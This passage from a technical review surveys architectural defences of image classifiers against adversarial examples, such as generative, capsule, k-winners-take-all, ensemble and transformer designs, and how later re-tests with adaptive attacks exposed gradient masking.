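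Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, made another attempt at a robust classifier, using variational autoencoders. These models encode each image as a short list of numbers, called its latent vector, and learn to rebuild the image from it. Li and colleagues reasoned that if adversarial examples lie away from the surface on which natural images lie, a classifier that models this surface should detect them. They also added a detector that rejects images with unusual class probabilities.

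On unperturbed images, the fully generative classifiers exceeded 98% accuracy on MNIST but stayed below 50% on CIFAR-10, so they were tested on a reduced task, distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs. For all ten classes, the generative model was given features from VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the version that Li and colleagues had found most robust. For each class, it draws ten latent vectors and scores them by four terms, including how well they rebuild the image and how well a second decoder predicts the class from them. Its answers were unreliable because it used so few draws, and resubmitting an unaltered test digit gave a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time.

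Only the label term differed much between classes. Projected gradient descent on that term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of the altered MNIST images and 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. Tramèr and colleagues then found a simpler attack on CIFAR-10, which changed an image until its VGG features matched those of an image from another class. It fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

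This re-test is weaker evidence against generative classifiers in general than it appears. In the attacked version, all classes shared one image decoder, and the label decoder, an ordinary discriminative network, effectively determined the classification. The CIFAR-10 classifier also modeled VGG features rather than pixels, so it inherited VGG's sensitivity to small changes in the input.

### Ten models of ten digits

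Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, avoided both weaknesses. Their method, which they call analysis by synthesis, trains a separate variational autoencoder on each digit. To classify an image, it searches each autoencoder for the latent vector whose output best matches the image, pixel by pixel. The search tries 8,000 random latent vectors for each digit and refines the best one with 50 gradient steps. They didn't use a trained encoder to guess the vector because an attacker could fool the encoder.

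The design gives a bound on how far an attacker must move. Let $d_c$ be the distance from the image to the closest picture that the model of class $c$ can produce. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes each of these distances by at most $\varepsilon$. If one ignores a smaller term for how plausible the latent vector is, the correct class $y$ stays closest as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{d_c - d_y}{2} \quad \text{for every other class } c.$$

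If the distances are 3 and 7, no perturbation smaller than 2 can change the answer. No hidden layer magnifies the perturbation, as is also true of RBF units that compare raw pixels. The bound assumes that the search finds the best latent vector, which Schott and colleagues could check only by experiment.

They attacked the model with gradient-based and gradient-free methods, with adversarial examples transferred from other models, and with an attack designed for it that moves the image towards the best reconstruction from another class. They reported state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST, whether changes were measured by the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm or the number of changed pixels. Most of the successful adversarial examples had begun to look like the other digit. They also found that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained to resist L-infinity changes, was as easy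 to fool with small L2 changes as an undefended network.

The L-infinity result depends partly on rounding each pixel to black or white, which suits MNIST. Mądry's network was more robust at a perturbation budget of 0.3, but the version with rounding would have been more robust at 0.35. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether their attacks on Li's classifier would also work on this one, but left the question as an exercise.

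### Energy-based and diffusion classifiers

On photographs, researchers first had to make generative classifiers accurate. The joint energy-based model, or JEM, published by Grathwohl and colleagues in 2019, starts from an ordinary classifier and reads its logits as a model of images too:

$$p(x) \propto \sum_y e^{z_y(x)}.$$

JEM is trained to assign higher probability to real images and lower probability to samples it generates itself. Before classifying an image, it can also move the image a few noisy steps towards a more probable one. Grathwohl and colleagues reported up to 47.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein measured 9.92% when they re-tested the model. JEM's class scores are still the logits of a deep network, and fitting real images better doesn't stop those logits from changing quickly near them.

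Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they model photographs much better than earlier methods did. To use one as a classifier, one adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the image, tells the model to assume class $y$, and measures its error in predicting that noise:

$$\text{score}(y) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\big\|^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$. The right class should help the model separate the image from the noise, so the error should be smallest for that class.

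Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. Their method also adjusts the image to make it more probable before scoring the classes. The best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's comparison had similar accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. But Chen, Dong and colleagues chose and ran the attacks on their own classifier. An attacker has to compute gradients through the adjustment and many random noise draws, and the history of randomised defences gives good reason to treat the result with caution until others have tried to break the classifier.

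Their 2024 follow-up, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, provides stronger evidence on this point. It adapts the classifier to noisy images and combines it with randomised smoothing, a voting method that gives a lower bound on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy exceeded 80% at an L2 budget of 0.25 and 70% at 0.5. No better attack can lower these figures, but they do not directly cover L-infinity changes of 8/255, which can have a much greater L2 length.

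With ten classes and 100 noise draws for each, the method needs 1,000 passes through a large network to classify one image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it needs 100,000, unless it discards unlikely classes early. Thorough attacks therefore also take a lot of computation, so evaluators may stop before they find the classifier's weaknesses.

Modelling the input seems to improve robustness on MNIST, where a model can come close to reproducing a digit and pixel distances between images are meaningful. Diffusion classifiers with certificates extend this evidence to CIFAR-10, at small L2 budgets. The evidence is much weaker for larger photographs with many classes. The failures of JEM and of Li's classifier show that a generative model protects a classifier only if the class is computed from the generative model itself and that model's output changes slowly with the pixels.

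### Capsule networks

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced a widely known form of capsule network in 2017. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length indicates whether some object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as angle and thickness. Each lower capsule predicts the output of every higher one. A procedure called routing then repeatedly gives more weight to predictions that agree. The capsules for a nose and a mouth, for example, should activate the capsule for a face only if both predict a face in the same position.

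The inventors of capsule networks could hope that, although an adversarial perturbation might activate some of the wrong parts, those parts would not agree with one another. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018), Hinton, Sabour and Frosst reported that a capsule network resisted white-box gradient attacks on pictures of toys far better than a convolutional network did. It did not do noticeably better against adversarial examples transferred from another convolutional network. Together, these results suggest that at least part of the advantage came from gradients that were hard to use, since routing makes them slow to compute and difficult to follow.

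Michels and colleagues tested this more broadly in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and found that attacks fooled capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021), Gu, Wu and Tresp showed how to avoid the routing by directly changing the votes of the lower capsules. This attack needs less computation and is more effective than one on the final output.

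Capsule networks offer another defence, because many include a decoder that rebuilds the image from the winning capsule. If a perturbed 4 activates the capsule for 9, the decoder should produce a 9, and the mismatch with the input would reveal the attack. Qin, Frosst and colleagues studied this check in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) and found that it caught many standard attacks. They then designed an attack to cause both a wrong answer and a small reconstruction error. It got past the check, though less often than standard attacks fool an unprotected network, and some of the images it produced resembled the target class. Gu and colleagues later evaded the detector too, by adding the goal of a small reconstruction error to their vote attack.

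## Sparse activations, noise, feedback and other changes inside the network

Some designers kept the usual output layer but changed how the network computes its features. They replaced the activation function, added noise, rebuilt the first layer or sent signals from later layers back to earlier ones. Several of these changes made gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still existed within the allowed perturbation size.

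### Keeping only the largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the main tests, $k$ was a tenth or a fifth of the layer's size. All the channels and positions of a convolutional layer compete together.

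The output jumps when one unit replaces another among the $k$ largest. Suppose a layer produces the values 3, 2.001 and 2.000, and keeps only the largest two ($k = 2$). The next unit has weights of 1, 5 and $-5$, so it receives $3 + 10.005 = 13.005$. If the second value drops to 2.000 and the third rises to 2.001, the layer keeps the third instead of the second, and the next unit receives $3 - 10.005 = -7.005$. With ReLUs, the same change would move the sum only from 3.005 to 2.995.

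Xiao and colleagues proved that the wider a layer with random weights is, the smaller the perturbation needed to change its set of winners. An attacker following the gradient therefore keeps running into jumps that the gradient doesn't predict. Xiao and colleagues aimed to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than to eliminate them. They argued that training still works because different images activate largely separate sets of units in a wide layer, so each weight update changes the winners for only a few images.

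They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. With ordinary training, it kept 13.1% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLUs. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%.

Croce and Hein re-tested an adversarially trained version with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44% on its own, while the attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced it to 39.99%. FAB, which uses gradients, did not lower accuracy at all from the clean 79.28%.

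An adaptive attack removed almost all of the remaining accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original test, but it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the margin between the correct class and its closest rival, they saw flat stretches separated by jumps, even though they changed the image by at most 0.1% of the pixel range. Averaging a function over nearby points smooths out such jumps, so they estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training.

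The new activation had thus undone the benefit of adversarial training, probably because the attack used in training was too weak against it.

Xiao and colleagues had tested for gradient masking with adversarial examples transferred from other networks, which did less damage than direct attacks. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claim of about 50% robust accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the transfer test did not cover an attacker who has the training data and can query the network.

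### Saturated units and associative memories

In 2017, Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks with a penalty, inspired by nerve cells, that pushes units towards the flat ends of their activation functions, where a small change in a unit's input hardly affects its output. These networks resisted gradient attacks on MNIST, including targeted attacks with many steps, even though they were trained without adversarial examples.

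Flat activations also give an attacker little gradient to follow. The derivative of the S-shaped function $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is $s(1-s)$. At $z = 20$, $s$ is about two billionths below 1. The usual 32-bit number format rounds $s$ to exactly 1, so the computed derivative is zero.

Brendel and Bethge replied the same year that the attacks on the saturated networks had failed because of numerical limits in the gradient computation. When they stabilised the gradients with a simple change, the attacks succeeded. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that the robustness of saturated networks was more than a numerical effect. The original argument also has a gap, because a saturated network still has to change its answer somewhere between two classes, and flat units don't guarantee that this happens far from the images.

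Krotov and Hopfield proposed dense associative memories in place of ordinary networks. Such a model stores patterns $\xi_\mu$ and gives each state $v$, which includes the pixels and the class units, an energy:

$$E(v) = -\sum_\mu \big(\max(\xi_\mu^\top v,\,0)\big)^n.$$

The model chooses the class that gives the lowest energy. With $n = 2$, it is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. As $n$ grows, the patterns that best match the image increasingly dominate. If two patterns match with strengths of 1 and 0.9, their influence on the class units differs by about 11% at $n = 2$ and by a factor of about 21 at $n = 30$. At large $n$, the classifier works more like a comparison with a few stored digits than a sum of many weak clues.

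In Krotov and Hopfield's 2017 tests on MNIST, adversarial examples made on models with a small $n$ mostly failed to fool models with a large $n$. When they moved images to the class boundary of a large-$n$ model, the images also looked ambiguous to people, as they should if the model and people rely on similar features. Neither result measures robust accuracy. Transfer is a weak attack, especially between models that work so differently, and one ambiguous image on a boundary doesn't rule out a closer boundary point that looks like the original.

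### Noise and a model of early vision

As with the randomised defences of 2018, an attacker has to average the gradient of a noisy network over many runs. Suppose one entry of the average gradient is 1, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single run gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 81%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. An attack that uses one run per step therefore moves many pixels the wrong way and can make a noisy network look robust.

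For this reason, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at every step when they attack a network with random components. They modify Square Attack to accept a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. They leave out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the class boundary that a little noise can undo them. But averaging isn't enough if the attack optimizes the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues needed a different loss to defeat a detector that checks how an image's logits respond to noise.

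VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a model of the primary visual cortex at the front of an ordinary ImageNet network. The model's fixed filters respond to stripes of various widths and angles, chosen to match recordings from monkeys. It then adds noise that grows with each unit's response, as in real neurons. The group hoped that a first stage closer to the brain's would make the rest of the network rely less on patterns that people can't see.

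On a benchmark that combined white-box attacks with image corruptions such as blur, VOneNets scored 18 percentage points higher than the networks they were built on and 3 points higher than the best earlier methods. The group averaged gradients over the noise when attacking, which made their test better than many. But the L-infinity budgets were at most 1/255, and the combined score doesn't show how much of the 3-point lead came from resisting attacks. The results support a real gain against very small perturbations, but not robustness at 4/255, the usual budget for adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

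### An ensemble over resolutions and layers

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies, achieved without adversarial training, that would have ranked near the top of RobustBench. Their method, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and small shifts, and feeds all the copies to the network together. A perturbation then has to work at every resolution at once. The method also trains a separate classifier on the features at each of several layers, because they had found that an attack on the final output often leaves the predictions from earlier layers correct.

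To combine these predictions, they designed a rule called CrossMax that stops one fooled classifier from outvoting the rest. It subtracts each classifier's highest logit from all its logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value from all the values for that class. Finally, it takes the median for each class. In this example, an attack has fooled the third classifier into giving "dog" an enormous logit:

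| Classifier | Cat, raw | Dog, raw | Cat, adjusted | Dog, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Combined | 3 (mean) | 18.3 (mean) | 0 (median) | −1 (median) |

An ordinary average would choose "dog", but CrossMax chooses "cat".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%. They also noted that attacks on their model produced changes that people could recognise as parts of the target class. Perturbations against an ordinary network usually look like noise, so this seemed to be strong evidence of robustness.

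Later that year Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr re-tested the method and found severe gradient masking, caused by its randomness and by its use of a median to combine the classifiers' predictions. A median depends on only one or two classifiers at a time, so its gradient gives an attacker no information about how to fool the others. Using standard techniques for adaptive attacks, the researchers reduced robust accuracy to below 15% on both CIFAR-100 (from 48%) and CIFAR-10 (from 62%).

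The ensemble may still be somewhat more robust than an ordinary network, but it is far less robust than adversarially trained ones. The re-test also shows that recognisable perturbations are poor evidence of robustness. A gradient attack can produce visible changes because the model's gradients do not lead it to smaller ones that would also work. AutoAttack had missed the problem even though it includes an attack that does not use gradients, probably because that attack also works poorly when the scores change at random.

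### Differential equations and spikes

A residual network adds a small correction to its features at each layer, $h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t)$. A neural differential equation makes this process continuous:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h, t).$$

A numerical solver follows the features from the input at time 0 to the output at time $T$. Two solutions of the differential equation never cross, so in one dimension the solution from an altered input stays between those from neighbouring inputs. Yan, Du and colleagues gave this as a reason for robustness in 2019 and reported that these networks resisted attacks better than ordinary convolutional ones. In many dimensions, though, two solutions can move apart without crossing. If the equation's right-hand side $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the distance between them can grow by a factor of up to $e^{LT}$, which is about 148 for $L = 5$ and $T = 1$.

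In 2020, Yifei Huang and colleagues designed a provably stable version. When they replaced only the first layer of a ResNet with it and used ordinary training, the network had 91.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.35% robust accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent with perturbations of up to 0.031. A comparable ResNet trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had 76.29% clean accuracy and 45.24% robust accuracy.

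The group then investigated this surprising result and found that the solver masks the gradient by choosing its step size separately for each input. The Carlini and Wagner attack and an attack without gradients both got past the masking. The group concluded that the robustness came mainly from the solver rather than from the stability of the equation. A proof of stability can limit how fast errors grow, but that limit may still be too large to protect an image.

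Spiking networks raise a similar problem. Their units send a pulse when their accumulated input passes a threshold, and otherwise send nothing. The derivative of this step is zero almost everywhere, so both training and attacks have to use a smooth substitute for it. Sharmin and colleagues reported in 2020 that spiking networks kept more accuracy under gradient attacks than ordinary networks did. However, an attack may fail because the substitute is a poor guide, so such comparisons are weak evidence that the spikes themselves make a network resistant.

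### A larger first filter

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, changed only the first layer. In a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, they enlarged that layer's filters from 3 by 3 pixels to 15 by 15 and increased their number from 16 to 256. They then added a step that replaces each value with the largest in the 5 by 5 square around it. They expected large filters to average out the perturbation before it reached the rest of the network.

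All the tests below used ordinary training and a budget of 1/255, and projected gradient descent ran for 40 steps.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | One gradient sign step | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, original | 91.26% | 42.86% | 27.03% | 12.41% |
| ResNet20, new first layer | 83.09% | 59.56% | 59.98% | 55.14% |
| VGG16, original | 92.42% | 60.60% | 54.94% | 43.83% |
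| VGG16, new first layer | 80.44% | 62.27% | 63.11% | 60.42% |
| EfficientNet-B0, original | 92.29% | 53.05% | 52.20% | 42.24% |
| EfficientNet-B0, new first layer | 87.14% | 64.95% | 66.23% | 62.27% |

The perturbation budget is an eighth of the usual one, and two of the three original networks still keep more than 40% accuracy under AutoAttack. Suresh and colleagues also compared their ResNet20 with an adversarially trained one that kept 36.47% accuracy at the same small budget. That was a weak baseline, since Mądry and colleagues' network had higher accuracy at eight times the budget.

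Forty steps of projected gradient descent did slightly less damage than one step to all three modified networks. This is a known sign of gradient masking, though the differences are about one percentage point or less. AutoAttack did more damage, so it is the better guide to the networks' robustness, but nobody has ruled out that an attack designed for this layer would do even more.

Large filters average out random noise but not a perturbation aligned with their weights. A filter of 15 by 15 colour pixels gives the attacker 675 inputs to align instead of 27. The new layer may still help by blocking fine-grained patterns, and Suresh and colleagues found that it weakened the high-frequency parts of the perturbation. Blocking these patterns would force the attacker to use broader ones, which may need a larger change.

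On ImageNet, the new layer gave no useful robustness by itself. After adversarial training, a ResNet-50 with the new layer had 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.32% for an earlier adversarially trained ResNet-50. The earlier network was again a weak baseline, since Croce and Hein had measured 27.6% for another adversarially trained ImageNet network at a perturbation limit of 4/255, four times as large as the limit used here.

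### Feedback and random silencing

In the brain, higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. Many researchers have reported that networks with similar feedback connections resist noise and attacks better, but the networks they compared often differed in other ways. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (2025), and the journal *Patterns* published a revised version in October 2026.

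They trained small networks with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. Each network processed an image for ten time steps, and every layer also received its own previous output. Half of the networks had a feedback connection from the last layer to the first. The networks without feedback had wider layers to keep the number of parameters almost equal, at about 1.6 million. They trained both kinds with and without dropout, which switched off each unit with a probability of 50% during training, and repeated each of the four combinations ten times from new random weights.

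All four network types reached about 70% clean accuracy. Under heavy random noise, feedback lowered accuracy in networks trained without dropout but raised it in those trained with dropout. Networks with both were the most accurate. idw's *Brain research* (2026), a press release on the study, says that feedback alone provided little benefit, but that combining it with dropout made networks substantially more robust, including to targeted changes that can cause misclassification.

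The evidence for that last claim is weak. Greco and colleagues used a single-step transfer attack, which required no information about the networks being tested. They trained a separate two-layer network, computed one gradient sign step on it, and tested the other networks on the resulting images. The perturbation sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, which includes the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). Even at 0.05, the plotted accuracies are roughly 34% to 40%, including those of the networks with neither feedback nor dropout. A competent white-box attack of that size should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero.

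In the attacks with larger budgets, feedback helped even in networks trained without dropout, although combining the two still worked best. The finding that feedback helps only with dropout therefore rests mainly on the tests with random noise.

In *Feedback Needs Noise*, Maier (2026) describes two further checks in the published version. Leaving dropout on during testing lowered accuracy for every network. Replacing dropout with Gaussian noise on the activations made the networks less robust, and feedback then gave no advantage. The benefit therefore seems to depend on dropout rather than on random activity in general, which weakens the comparison with noisy neurons. The published study used the same transferred attack, which Maier also calls relatively weak.

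Greco and colleagues propose that feedback confines the network's activity to fewer independent directions. They estimated the number of these directions in the first layer, and only feedback combined with dropout reduced it for clean, noisy and attacked images alike. Having fewer directions could make a network harder to fool, but an attacker may still be able to push the activity along those that remain.

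An adaptive test would be fairly simple. The networks use no dropout at test time, so an attacker would have no randomness to average out. Projected gradient descent could follow the gradient back through all ten time steps to the pixels, and a gradient-free attack could check for gradient masking.

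## Transformers compared with convolutional networks

Most of the networks tested so far are convolutional. Vision transformers, which appeared in 2020, process images quite differently, and in 2021 several groups reported that transformers resist adversarial examples better than convolutional networks do. Some groups tested networks with ordinary training and others measured how much a design gains from adversarial training, and the findings differ between the two cases.

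A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. A unit in an early layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine these local results over larger areas. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches that don't overlap. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16, and a matrix turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector. Each layer then updates every patch's vector using all the others, a step called attention. It adds to the vector of patch $i$ a weighted average

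$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} \propto e^{q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d}.$$

The network computes the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$, each with $d$ entries, from the patches' current vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one. The new vector for a patch that shows an ear can therefore include information from a distant patch that shows a tail, even in the first layer.

### After ordinary training

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on published ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images. In the table, ViT-S, DeiT-B and Swin-S are transformers and the other two are convolutional. The attack budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1.

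| Network | Parameters | Extra training images | 40 gradient steps, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 49 million | 14 million | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 87 million | none | 55.6% | 42.7% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | 50 million | none | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | none | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
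| ResNet-50, pre-trained | 26 million | 940 million | 24.7% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ViT-S has a large advantage over ResNet-50 only at a budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one level on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Saving the altered picture in an ordinary image file would usually round such a change away. At a budget of 0.01, about two and a half levels, every network in the table has zero accuracy.

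A weak attack can create a false difference in robustness between networks. Swin-S, for example, seems clearly more robust than ResNet-50 under 40 steps of projected gradient descent, but it is less robust under AutoAttack.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, tested attacks that could change each pixel by at most one intensity level. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, transformers resisted these attacks better than convolutional networks of equal size. When both were first trained on about 13 million images, the convolutional networks did better against an attack with a single gradient step, and the transformers did better against one with eight steps. The eight-step attack was weak because each step was an eighth of a level, so a pixel could change by the full level only if every step moved it in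 the same direction.

The two groups also disagree about pre-training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that more pre-training made networks more robust, while Shao and colleagues found no benefit. The first group controlled its comparison better, because it kept the architecture the same and changed only the data, but the second group used stronger attacks.

At ordinary perturbation budgets, the difference in robustness between the two families disappears under strong attacks. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) attacked four transformers and four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. After one gradient sign step, the largest transformer still correctly classified 56.3% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 29.0% for a ResNet-164 and 85.2% for a large pre-trained convolutional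 network. Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, reduced all eight models to 0.0%.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared networks of different sizes and with different training. They trained DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and a ResNet-50 with 25 million on ImageNet for 100 epochs. On clean images, the transformer's accuracy was 76.8% and the ResNet's was 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 0.001, the transformer classified 22.1% of images correctly and the ResNet 17.8%, a far smaller gap than in Shao's comparison. Accuracy fell to 0% for both networks when the limit was raised to 4/255.

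Even the remaining gap may not come from the architecture, because only the transformer was trained with heavy augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images. Bai and colleagues tested the effect of augmentation using a different attack, which pastes textured patches over up to 10% of the picture. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but the ResNet's accuracy rose to 49.1% when they trained it with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another.

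Transformers may still differ in which perturbations harm them. Shao and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 0.01 and then kept only their coarse or only their fine patterns. The fine patterns alone reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 to 3.3% and that of the transformer ViT-B to 33.4%, while the coarse patterns left them at 59.0% and 55.8%. The coarse filter kept about 2% of the frequencies and the fine one about 73%, which makes the comparison between coarse and fine uneven. But the same filters were used for both networks, so ViT-B seems less sensitive to fine detail. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) similarly finds that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones.

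Shao's group also reported higher certified accuracy for transformers, using randomized smoothing with a separate network that removes the noise before classification. At an L2 budget of 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. Much of this gap probably comes from the denoising. ViT-S was already 17 points more accurate on denoised images with no attack, and the group found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNet.

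### After adversarial training

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on single-step adversarial examples with a budget of 4/255. The transformer's usual heavy augmentation left it with about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. When the transformer was trained with the ResNet's settings, its accuracy under a 100-step attack was 8.4 points lower than with its own settings. Using the ResNet's settings for both networks would therefore have understated the transformer's robustness.

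With suitable training for each, DeiT-S had 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 had 26.41%. Replacing the ResNet's ReLUs with GELUs, the smooth activation that transformers normally use, raised its accuracy to 35.51%. The two networks still used different optimisers and augmentation, because the transformer's settings made the ResNet's adversarial training unstable or made it collapse. Even so, the result shows that a convolutional network can match the transformer without attention.

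A smooth activation probably helps because the gradient of a ReLU jumps at zero, which makes both the training attack and the weight updates less reliable. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues similarly found that their gradient penalty worked on a ResNet-50 only with smooth activations.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, measured how much robustness depends on the first layer, or stem. They replaced the layer that cuts the image into patches with a few small, overlapping convolutions. They also compared a basic training method with a fuller one, which starts from a normally trained network, adds heavy augmentation and runs for 300 epochs instead of 50. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and its isotropic version processes patches as a transformer does but uses convolutions instead of attention.

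| Network | Basic training, patches | Basic training, convolutional stem | Full training, patches | Full training, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 37.6% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 33.5% | 44.2% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 34.4% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The new stem added 0.5 to 4.1 points, and the fuller training added 11.5 to 13.7. Giving only one family the fuller training could easily reverse the ranking. Attention itself made little difference, since ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt were within 0.2 points of each other with patch stems and 2.2 points apart with convolutional ones.

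The stem mattered more against attacks not used in training. With full training, it raised accuracy at an L2 budget of 2 from 38.0% to 48.4% for ConvNeXt-T and from 37.5% to 50.4% for ViT-S. Among larger networks with the new stem and the same training, ConvNeXt-B was more accurate than ViT-B at 4/255 (56.1% against 54.7%) but less accurate under the L2 attack (49.1% against 56.3%). Singh and colleagues conclude that neither family is clearly better.

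In Shao's tests, putting convolutions in front of a transformer had the opposite effect. ViT-B's accuracy at 0.001 fell from 39.8% to 27.7% when it took the features of a ResNet as input instead of raw patches. Shao and colleagues suggest convolutional layers help a network learn fine patterns that are useful but fragile. Adversarial training discourages a network from using such patterns, which may be why convolutional layers help in adversarially trained networks. A design's robustness after ordinary training is therefore a poor guide to how much it gains from adversarial training.

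### Width, depth and other details

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the depth of a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. The network has three groups of layers, called stages, and the researchers adversarially trained all 125 combinations of five possible depths per stage. The standard network ranked 45th in robustness to a 20-step attack, and the top-ranked network had about half as many parameters. The top five all had a much shallower last stage than the standard network.

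Making the last stage narrower worked about as well, and Huang and colleagues used that rule to build a larger network. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack than a standard network of about the same size, depending on the training method. They attribute the gain to a smaller Lipschitz constant. Greater width and depth raise the upper bound on this constant, and in their measurements a narrower last stage made the network's output change less under attack, although the early stages still needed their capacity.

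Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, combined four changes to a ResNet-50 for ImageNet while keeping its size almost constant. The figures below are for a quick form of adversarial training and a ten-step attack at 4/255:

- Making the network deeper and narrower, with a very short last stage, raised robust accuracy from 30.6% to 33.9%.
- A wider stem that shrinks the image later raised it to 34.9%.
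- Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel according to what all the channels contain, raised it to 36.4%.
- Replacing ReLUs with the smooth activation SiLU raised it to 39.7%.

With full adversarial training, the redesigned network had 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.0% for the original. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 63.9% to 70.2%, but this explains only part of the gain. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, the redesigned network still classified about 63% correctly under attack, compared with 55% for the original.

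On CIFAR-10 the gains were mostly between 0.3 and 3.5 points. For the largest network, trained with 50 million generated images, the redesign raised robust accuracy only from 70.69% to 71.07%. Better training data may therefore reduce the benefit of changing the architecture. Gains from individual changes also don't simply add up. *RobArch* (2023) found that combining the best individual settings for width made a network less robust.

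### State-space models and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A state-space model reads the patches in sequence and keeps a running summary, $h_t$, instead of comparing every patch with every other:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

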